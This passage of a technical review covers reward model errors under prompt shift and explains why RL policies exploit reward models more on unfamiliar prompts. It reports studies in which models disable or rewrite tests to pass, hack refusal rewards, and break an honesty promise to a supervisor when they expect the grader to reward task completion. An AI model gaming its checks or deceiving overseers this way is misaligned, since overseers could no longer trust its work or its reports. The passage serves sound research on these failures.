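$$\tilde e(x,y) = e(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e(x,y')\big]$$

Prompt shift does harm mainly by enlarging $\tilde e$, which distorts the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

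A reward model can rank answers correctly but misjudge how much better one is than another. If it doubles every difference in score on one kind of prompt, the optimal policy for those prompts is the same as if the KL penalty had been halved. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that scores vary much more on data from outside the training distribution. If this also holds among answers to a single prompt, the penalty is in effect weakest where the scores are least reliable. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, as GRPO does, removes this problem but can exaggerate tiny differences. When a reward model gives eight answers nearly the same score, differences of 0.01 become advantages as large as those on a prompt where the scores differ by a whole point.

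### When the constant matters

PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes PPO's updates. Until the second network has learned the constant for a new kind of prompt, every sampled response scores higher than predicted (or lower, if the constant is negative), and training makes whichever responses were sampled more likely (or less). These changes roughly cancel over many samples because probabilities must sum to one, so the constant mainly adds noise.

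Differences between prompts in a reward model's average score matter more when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to pick the best responses in a large pool as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested the effect of these differences on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. They selected the 30% of responses with the highest scores, then repeated the selection after adjusting each score by subtracting the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. The subtraction can't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models.

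The constants therefore carry some useful information about which prompts have good answers, even though pairwise training doesn't determine them. But they are very noisy. On HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, differences between prompts explained 34% to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores and almost none of the variance in human ratings. A score threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Likewise, if a developer changes the prompts midway through a run, the average reward may jump or drop even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

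### The blind guess

A reward model can also misjudge an answer because it lacks the knowledge to check it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a fine-tuned model outputs when a question concerns something its pretraining barely covered. Training examples about such things are hard to fit one by one, because the pretrained model contains no useful association between the question and the answer. Training can still lower the average loss on them by finding the single output that suits them best as a group:

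$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. The output $P_{\text{unf}}$ doesn't depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". They hypothesise that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and defaults to it whenever it is later given an unfamiliar question.

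They tested the idea mainly on Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and short factual questions from TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they gave it to the pretrained model after a few worked examples. An MMLU question counted as more unfamiliar the less probability the model gave the correct answer, and a TriviaQA question the more of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

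In one MMLU experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter. When those training answers were instead split evenly between B and C, the predictions moved towards 50% for each of those two letters.

In an experiment on TriviaQA, a model trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions learned to give that answer to unfamiliar test questions. A control model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions gave that answer about equally often whether or not it knew the subject.

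In reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether a policy guesses or abstains on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so choosing at random among four options earns $0.25\times 2 - 0.75\times 3 = -1.75$ on average. The policy guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when doing so scored 0.

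Reward models behaved the same way. Kang and colleagues trained them to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half the answers to familiar training questions were correct. When all the answers to unfamiliar training questions were correct, the model's scores on unfamiliar test questions moved towards 1, even for wrong answers, and when all those training answers were incorrect, the scores moved towards 0, even for right answers.

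A reward model that gives every answer to a question the same score does no direct damage, by the argument about constants, though it also teaches the policy nothing. The damage comes when answers to the same prompt contain different amounts of unfamiliar material. Suppose a reward model scores a biography fact by fact, with 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one, and that it gives an unfamiliar fact a probability $p$ of being correct. Adding that fact changes the expected score by

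$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 0.6. If the policy's claims about an obscure person are right 20% of the time, each one lowers the true reward by 2 points on average. A reward model whose guess is 0.8 raises the score by 1 point for each claim, so the policy learns to invent more. With a guess of 0.1, each claim costs 2.5 points, and the policy learns to leave it out.

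### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues used this to design what they call conservative reward models, whose blind guess is low. They build one in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the task, or show it a few examples.
2. Have it respond to a set of task prompts.
3. Label the responses with their true rewards.
4. Train a reward model on the labelled responses, starting from the same pretrained model.

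When a prompt is unfamiliar to the pretrained model, the model's responses are mostly wrong and get low labels. The reward model starts with the same gaps in knowledge, so the examples unfamiliar to it mostly have low labels.

They compared this conservative reward model with a standard one on two tasks, writing short biographies and describing the plots of books and films. Both reward models started from Llama 2 7B and were trained on labelled responses to the same prompts, 10,000 per task. Llama 2 7B wrote the responses used to train the conservative model, and GPT-3.5, a stronger model, wrote those used to train the standard one. Llama 2 7B presumably could not check many of GPT-3.5's correct statements, so training on them would teach a reward model that unfamiliar claims tend to be true. The labels came from FActScore, an automated pipeline that breaks a text into individual facts and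 checks each against retrieved sources.

On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the rewards of held-out responses from the fine-tuned policy, while the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then used PPO to train one policy against each reward model. The two policies stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained against the conservative model stated far fewer false ones at every level of familiarity. It also stated at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned policy it started from, and fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the fine-tuned policy invented a small yellow dog and its owner. The policy trained against the conservative model briefly described a series of films featuring puppets.

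The experiment shows that a reward model's training data affects how much a policy fabricates, but the conservative model's low guesses on unfamiliar prompts may not be the only reason. The conservative model was also trained on responses much like those it later scored, because they came from the same pretrained model as the policy. Training a standard reward model on GPT-3.5 responses, with the unfamiliar, highly rated ones removed, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

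Kang and colleagues also used the same prompts for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and tested on held-out prompts from the same source. They measured unfamiliarity against pretraining knowledge, so a request for an actor's biography can be ordinary and still be one that the reward model can't judge. The coefficient $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would probably be close to 1 in this setting and fail to reveal the problem. The findings apply to prompt shift when the new prompts involve subjects that pretraining barely covered. Adding labelled examples on such subjects may then mostly change the reward model's guess, without teaching it to tell true claims from false ones.

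### What translated prompts measure

In their early translation test, LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They used the Bradley-Terry probability of the higher-scoring summary as the confidence, sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

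| Translated from English | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translating only the prompts slightly improved calibration, while translating the responses made it clearly worse.

LeVine and colleagues also altered the English text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When they altered a few words in the responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, which left it overconfident. When they altered many, its confidence fell too, and it became better calibrated than on the original text. Confidence was therefore most misleading for responses just outside the training data, and a policy's responses probably drift there first. Translation had about the same effect as altering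 15% of the words.

The last column of the table shows how well they could detect the shift using the energy score, a measure borrowed from image classification:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_\varphi(x,y_0)} + e^{r_\varphi(x,y_1)}\big)$$

The percentage is the chance that this score correctly separates a random translated example from a random original one. Performance on translated prompts was poor, with a false-positive rate of about 71% when the threshold was set for a true-positive rate of 95%.

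The energy score $S$ is a weak warning of exploitation because it can't show whether the reward model ranks two answers correctly. Swapping the answers' rewards reverses the ranking but leaves $S$ unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to both rewards changes $S$ by exactly $-c$, even though this error usually does no harm. $S$ might still help find prompts that look unusual.

Translating the prompts is a mild test of unfamiliar prompts because the content and the criteria for a good summary stay the same. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have represented the translated text much like the English because it began as a multilingual pretrained model. Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected, which suggests that the reward model scored the summaries largely without using the prompts. If so, it would be robust to unfamiliar prompts in summarisation but unreliable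 on tasks where the right answer depends on the request in the prompt.

### Prompts that change which answer is best

Zhou and Li (2026) tested that dependence in *RMGAP*. They generated four answers to each of 1,097 questions, differing in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. They then had language models write four prompts that were more specific than the original question, each intended to make a different answer the best one. For example, the prompt for a terse, highly formal answer defining armed robbery requested a precise legal definition, while the prompt for a long, chatty answer was about a safety workshop for teenagers.

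The same four answers appear under every version of the question, so the test isolates the effect of the prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same answer each time and be right exactly 25% of the time, or 50% when comparing pairs. The best of 24 reward models scored 49.27% with four answers and 69.97% with pairs. So these models use the prompt, but often not enough to override a general preference for one answer. Some of the errors may come from the test itself, since some prompts could suit more than one answer and people checked only a random 20% of the items.

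In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a mechanism for how training on one prompt carries over to another. Let $h_{x,y}$ be the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response, and suppose that training changes only the final layer that turns this into a score. One update on a labelled pair then changes the score of a new prompt and response, $(\bar x,\bar y)$, by

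$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = k\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $k$ is positive and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two lists point in the same direction. Subtracting the same expression for another response to the new prompt, $\bar y'$, gives the change in their difference, which is the part that matters for training:

$$\Delta\big[r(\bar x,\bar y) - r(\bar x,\bar y')\big] = k\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y} - h_{\bar x,\bar y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

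Comparing two recipes thus helps a reward model rank two tax answers only if the direction from worse to better is similar for both. If the directions are unrelated, the comparison provides no information about tax answers. If they are opposed, perhaps because detail improves a recipe but clutters a tax answer, the comparison makes the ranking worse. Translating a prompt probably leaves the direction almost unchanged, which would explain why it does so little damage.

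Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, using six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback's general instructions, the ordinary models did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. In a small experiment, the better response always agreed with a statement. When the researchers reworded the responses, the ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

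The 2024 paper that found ordinary reward models better under both prompt and response shift tested only summaries and general instructions. The two sets of results are compatible if an ordinary reward model's advantage extends to new wording but not to new kinds of task. Robustness to rewording is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can handle an unfamiliar domain.

Generative reward models, which reason in text before judging, can have the same problem. In *RM-OPD* (2026), training one on a mixture of three specialist domains lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 59.43% to 58.14%, while training separate specialists and then combining them raised it to 60.98%. Differences this small could be noise. On creative writing, training on the mixture worked better when the reward model compared pairs of answers, but combining specialists worked better when it had to pick the best of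 several.

### Does accuracy on a test set predict the policy?

Test formats also complicate comparisons between benchmarks. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are previously unreleased questions from real users, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. New prompts may account for some of the drop, but the tasks are also harder, and most require picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that picks the better response in 90% of pairs would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent, so the format alone could produce most of the drop.

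In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked what kind of reward model test best predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold model directly. They used both best-of-n sampling and PPO, without a KL penalty.

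A proxy reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Testing on responses from the model being optimised lowered the correlation to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it only to 0.65 for PPO. The most informative comparisons for best-of-n were between a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, which moves the policy further, they were between a very good response and a middling one. A test set needs to include responses of the quality that the policy will be choosing between by the end of training.

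Matching the category of the test prompts to that of the task improved prediction under best-of-n but not under PPO. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor for four of the five categories. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO because it updates one set of weights for all of them. Best-of-n changes no weights, so an error on one prompt can't affect the answer to another. Rewriting the test prompts also weakened prediction steadily under PPO and less under best-of-n.

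These results need not conflict with LeVine and colleagues' finding that changing the responses lowered accuracy more than changing the prompts. LeVine and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell, while Wen and colleagues measured how well an accuracy test predicts the order of the policies. If a new source of responses lowers every reward model's accuracy by seven points, the reward models' ranking stays the same, and the test predicts the order of the policies as well as before. Wen and colleagues' reward models also differed only in the number of wrong labels in their training data, so their experiment shows how to choose among noisy reward models but is weaker evidence about one that is accurate on familiar prompts and fails on new ones.

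Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments come closer to that case. The training prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data, and the initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Six reward models trained on the same data scored only 49.8 to 60.0 on RewardBench 2, but PPO with them raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Two others, trained on Skywork's preference data, scored higher on the benchmark, at 65.6 and 66.7, but PPO with them raised the average only to 58.5 and 57.0. This gap fits the idea that a reward model does worse on prompts it wasn't trained for, even if it scores higher on a general benchmark. However, the Tülu data include responses from the policy that PPO started from, so the gap could also come from unfamiliar responses.

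## Why a language model is likelier to settle on exploits when prompts are unfamiliar

A policy may exploit a reward model more on unfamiliar prompts even if the reward model is no less accurate there, because the policy has fewer good responses to offer. Unfamiliar here means unfamiliar to the policy, not to the reward model. The argument runs as follows:

1. On an unfamiliar prompt, the policy rarely produces a good response.
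2. It can still produce responses that only look good to the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes more probable whatever the policy samples and the reward model scores highly.
4. So on unfamiliar prompts, training mostly reinforces exploits.

A correct answer about inheritance tax requires some knowledge of inheritance tax, but a long, confident answer with neat headings does not.

### An illustration

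Suppose that on every prompt, the reward model gives 1 to good responses, 1 to exploits and 0 to everything else, so it makes the same mistake everywhere. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of each response that scores 1 by $e^{1/0.25} \approx 54.6$ before normalising. The starting percentages in the table below are invented for illustration.

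| Prompt | Good responses, before and after | Exploits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40% → 93% | 2% → 5% |
| Unfamiliar | 1% → 13% | 5% → 65% |
| Unfamiliar, exploits as rare as on the familiar prompt | 1% → 21% | 2% → 42% |
| Unfamiliar, exploits rarer still | 1% → 30% | 0.5% → 15% |

On the unfamiliar prompt in the second row, exploits outnumber good responses by five to one both before and after training, because the two have the same score. Training removes most of the other responses, which made up 94% of the output at the start. With this penalty, the reward model would have to score good responses 0.40 points higher than exploits just to make them equally common on that prompt. On the familiar prompt, exploits would need to score 0.75 points higher than good responses to become as common.

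If exploits have the same true reward as other poor responses, average true reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 on the familiar prompt and from 0.01 to 0.13 on the unfamiliar one, even though the policy exploits the reward model on the unfamiliar prompt. But some exploits are worse than an ordinary failure. If invented tax advice has a true reward of −1 and an admission of ignorance has 0, the average on the unfamiliar prompt falls from −0.04 to −0.52.

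A similar argument applies to learned reward models, which give graded scores, and it does not assume any particular exploit. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for any other, and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.25 on every prompt, independent of quality. On a familiar prompt where 40% of responses are good, the true reward has a variance of 0.24, so about half of the variation in scores reflects quality. On an unfamiliar prompt where 1% are good, the true reward has a variance of only 0.01, so about 4% of the variation in scores reflects quality. Training on the unfamiliar prompt therefore selects mostly on the reward model's errors, even though they are no larger there. Any tendency of the reward model to overestimate wrong answers on unfamiliar prompts would add to this effect.

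### What happens when the policy has no ready solution

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) compared tasks that a model can nearly do already with tasks that are new to it. They studied language drift, in which a model's written reasoning becomes odd or illegible, during training with rewards from a program that checks the final answer. They excluded reward hacking, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

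They trained three small pretrained models on the GSM8K maths problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, using five random seeds for each. To measure legibility, they showed other small models increasingly long portions of a trained model's reasoning, without the question, and had them guess its final answer. A negative number in the last column means reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

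| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 0.02 |

The untrained models tended to answer a question and then write new questions. The program rewarded only the last answer, which for Qwen was correct 20% of the time. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had no such easy gain, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller found the same pattern when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

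The program didn't check the reasoning, so the reward did nothing to keep it readable. A learned reward model also leaves some qualities of a response unchecked, and those may change most when the policy has no established way to earn the score. For both Llama and Gemma, models trained from different seeds also had more trouble following one another's reasoning, which means the reasoning had changed in different ways across runs. If exploits vary in the same way, repeated runs on unfamiliar prompts could settle on different ones.

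With three models and one dataset, novelty is hard to separate from other differences between the model families. A model that solves 8% of problems on average can triple its score by more reliably finding solutions it already finds occasionally, so Sullivan and Koller are wrong to treat the large relative gains of Llama and Gemma as a clear sign of new behaviour.

### An exploit earns more when success is rare

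*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests the argument most directly. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems and studied how the model exploits language-model judges. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model, recorded whether each answer was actually correct. Before training, the study sampled eight answers from the model on each of 21,845 problems to sort them by difficulty. The hard pool contained problems that the model solved once or twice, with an average accuracy of 16.6%. The easy pool, which was the same size, contained problems that it solved five to seven times, with an average accuracy of 76.1%.

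Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, where an exploit that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. The definition of the group-relative advantage explains the direction of this difference. With rewards of 0 and 1, and a share $s$ of the group earning a 1, each rewarded response has the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}$$

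An exploit's advantage is 2.65 if it is the only one of eight responses to earn reward, but 0.58 if five correct answers also earn reward.

Both pools came from the same collections of problems, so a change of source can't explain the difference. Six judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own responses, so they weren't generally poor. They may still have been easier to fool on hard problems, which would explain part of the effect. A hard problem can also be of a familiar kind. The hard pool left out problems that the policy never solved, so the experiment doesn't cover the extreme case in which there is no good response to reinforce.

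The exact solution in the illustration leaves out this extra reward for exploits because it assumes that training can raise the probability of each successful attempt separately. But a policy that hasn't learned tax law can't distinguish the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. If training can change only how often the policy attempts a real answer and how often it exploits, an exploit always scores 1, while an attempt scores 1 about 41% of the time on the familiar prompt and 1% on the unfamiliar one. With the same penalty, exploits then make up 18% of responses on the familiar prompt and 73% on the unfamiliar one, compared with 5% and 65% in the table.

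### How a rare behaviour grows

The share of a behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning and the reward it earns go a long way towards predicting its later share. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics for this, in which a behaviour's share $p$ grows in proportion to $p$ times its average advantage. Applied to the reward itself, the equation becomes

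$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group of responses, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. With that constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The report adds that behaviours present after fine-tuning can become much more or much less common during reinforcement learning, so their starting share alone is a poor forecast.

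In the illustration, 42% of responses to the familiar prompt earn reward at the start, compared with 6% of responses to the unfamiliar one. By this equation, reward would at first rise about half as fast on the unfamiliar prompt as on the familiar one, so a short run might stop before the exploits become common.

Under the same equation, two behaviours that earn equal reward keep their relative shares. Ordinary policy-gradient updates can widen the gap between them, because the policy samples the more common behaviour more often and so reinforces it more. In the simplest case, there is one good response, one exploit and one other response, each with its own parameter, and no KL penalty. If the good response starts at 1% of samples and the exploit at 5%, then by the time 90% of samples earn reward, the exploit makes up 88% of all samples and the good response 2%. The exploit's lead has grown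 from five to one to almost fifty to one. Language models share parameters among many responses, so real runs will differ, but an early lead can matter more than it does in the KL-penalised solution.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traced this kind of growth from a known starting point. In its task, the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Programs compute both rewards, so the experiment concerns amplification in general, not the errors of a learned reward model.

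Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for fine-tuning and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which the filter couldn't catch because it relied on the same test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution, for example by making the test always return "True". This supports the second premise, since rewriting the test is no harder when the arithmetic is difficult.

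Without fine-tuning on data that included a small share of bad examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start, but many began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

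To isolate the effect of that share, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Every model started cheating earlier when the share was larger. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with all three mixtures, so the share affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger ones.

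Fine-tuning also affected which exploit appeared. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's examples, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the target to a number it could reach.

Some models began to cheat once their true reward stopped rising, as one would expect if they had run out of problems they could solve. Others gave up correct solutions they had been finding, probably because disabling a test always produces a pass, while an honest attempt sometimes fails. Neither pattern shows an effect of unfamiliar prompts, because the reinforcement learning problems were new examples of the same game.

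### Failures that training creates and failures it inherits

A policy that exploits its reward after training may have behaved the same way before training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate exploits learned in training from behaviour that was already present, using models that answer questions about images. In their main task, the model was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One of the rewards they tested scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the results.

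Yao and colleagues compare two rates. The reward hacking rate is the share of all the trained policy's responses that the judge classifies as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among only the prompts where the trained policy earned a higher proxy reward than the fine-tuned model it started from. They conclude that training creates failures when the second rate is higher than the first, as it was for several rewards and model sizes.

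Writing $H$ for a response that the judge classifies as hacking and $U$ for a rise in proxy reward on that prompt, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid U)}{P(H)} = \frac{P(U\mid H)}{P(U)}$$

The second number is therefore larger exactly when reward rises more often among hacked responses than among responses in general, which is evidence that the reward favoured hacking. It doesn't establish that the failures are new, because the calculation doesn't account for whether the fine-tuned model had already hacked on the same prompt. Counting the prompts on which only the trained policy hacks would measure new failures directly. Better evidence of new damage is that the judge rated the 2-billion-parameter policy's answers almost a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than the fine-tuned model's.

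Models hacked the reward more often on ambiguous questions, which lie near the boundary between harmless and risky, than on clear ones. With the reward that favoured refusals, the rate rose from 42.6% on clear questions to 48.1% on ambiguous ones for the 2-billion-parameter model, and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues doubt that difficulty alone explains this and blame the design of the reward, which pushes the policy to refuse where refusing is most debatable. Another of their results fits this explanation. A reward that also matched keywords against reference answers cut the smaller model's rate on clear questions from 42.6% to 25.5%, about three times as large a change as ambiguity made. A rise in exploitation on a new kind of prompt therefore does not by itself show that the policy lacked good responses there.

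### Hard prompts may offer fewer easy exploits

The second premise is the weakest. If a prompt is so far from the policy's training data that good responses become rare, exploits may become rare too. In the last row of the illustration's table, where exploits start at 0.5%, good responses remain twice as common as exploits after training.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models cheated less often as an exploit became harder to reach. Five models played the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a file system that contained the solution. The experimenters set six levels of difficulty, from a plainly visible file to one encrypted and buried among many folders, and ran each model 30 times per level. The average rate of cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. These tests involved no further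 training, but training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never finds. Researchers at ByteDance also found, in their own training runs, that prompts with low initial scores were less prone to exploitation.

Very hard prompts can also leave training with nothing to reinforce. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, Gemma started with lower accuracy than Llama, yet its language drifted less. They attribute this to scarce rewards, since a group of responses that all score 0 produces no update. If 0.5% of responses are exploits and none are good, only about 4% of groups of eight contain a response that earns reward.

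This protection depends on the kind of reward. A pass/fail test often gives every response in a group the same score. A scalar reward model almost never does, so some response scores highest even when all eight are bad, and algorithms that divide by the standard deviation enlarge small differences. The most common exploits of learned reward models, such as length, formatting and a confident tone, are also no harder to use on obscure subjects. The objection is therefore strong for hidden files and well-written tests, but considerably weaker for the stylistic exploits of a learned reward model.

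The argument could be tested by adding demonstrations while holding the reward model fixed. If demonstrations raised the share of good responses on the unfamiliar prompt from 1% to 20% and left exploits at 5%, exploits would end at about 19% instead of 65%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning supplied abilities that reinforcement learning struggled to discover, because the model earned no useful reward on difficult examples. The demonstrations used in the test would need to be free of exploits, since those in *Countdown-Code* also introduced exploits.

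### The rival account: a general tendency to seek reward

A policy may also exploit a reward model on new prompts because of a strategy it learned on other prompts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (a reward model, a test program or any other process that scores responses) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any training environment, so varied training might favour this strategy over skills that help in only one environment. The policy could then apply the strategy to prompts unlike any it had trained on.

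A reward-seeking policy behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers, by fine-tuning them on invented documents, and measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged.

They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints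 also sided more with the grader's supposed preferences in coding style, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

The coding results are the hardest to explain with the policy-side argument. One choice was between two common ways of writing a loop in Python, and o3 could easily write either, so a shortage of good responses can't account for the shift. But Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training and the model's beliefs about the grader, not how familiar the prompts were.

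*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also links reinforcement learning to more exploitation. It compares two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, exploited them far more often than V3. R1-Zero might have learned a general strategy or a collection of particular tricks, so the result fits either account.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, sets out the case for the general strategy in a toy model. In each environment, the policy's expected reward is

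$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell,$$

where $p$ is the probability that it reasons about reward, $s$ is what it earns when it does, and $\ell$ is what it earns by relying on skills specific to that environment. If $s$ is larger than $\ell$, training raises $p$. The number of environments matters because learning in one can carry over to others. Suppose a fixed training budget is spread evenly over 100 environments, that reward-seeking carries over at a tenth of its strength and that local skills don't carry over at all. Each environment then receives 1% of the budget's effect on its local skill but 10.9% of the effect on reward-seeking. In the essay's simulations, a rarer starting tendency needed more varied training to become dominant, but with enough variety it still did.

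Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops this reasoning into a formal framework called trait selection decomposition. A trait is any feature a response either has or lacks, such as reasoning about the grader, and the framework measures the separate training pressures that make it more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. If so, adding unfamiliar prompts would also affect how the model responds to other prompts, because it makes the training mixture more varied.

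The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the tendency, or the o3 result may depend on details of o3's training run.

Exploits may become common on unfamiliar prompts because good responses are scarce there, or because the policy carries over a tendency to exploit from elsewhere. Timing is better evidence for distinguishing these accounts than prompt difficulty. If scarcity is the cause, exploits should become common only as training on those prompts proceeds, whereas a carried-over tendency should make them common from the first step. Finding exploits mainly on hard prompts fits both accounts, because even a reward-seeking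 policy would exploit less on prompts where an honest answer scores just as well.

Khalifa and colleagues found some evidence of this carry-over. Models that had learned to cheat at the arithmetic game also wrote more exploitative solutions on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they had not been trained on. A habit of gaming visible tests would be enough to produce this result, even if the policy had no representation of its grader.

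## What happened in training runs that changed the prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance expanded a set of training prompts from one million to six million. The original prompts came from public sources and human annotators. Most of the new ones came from open-source collections of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and creative-writing tasks. ByteDance trained policies of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters.

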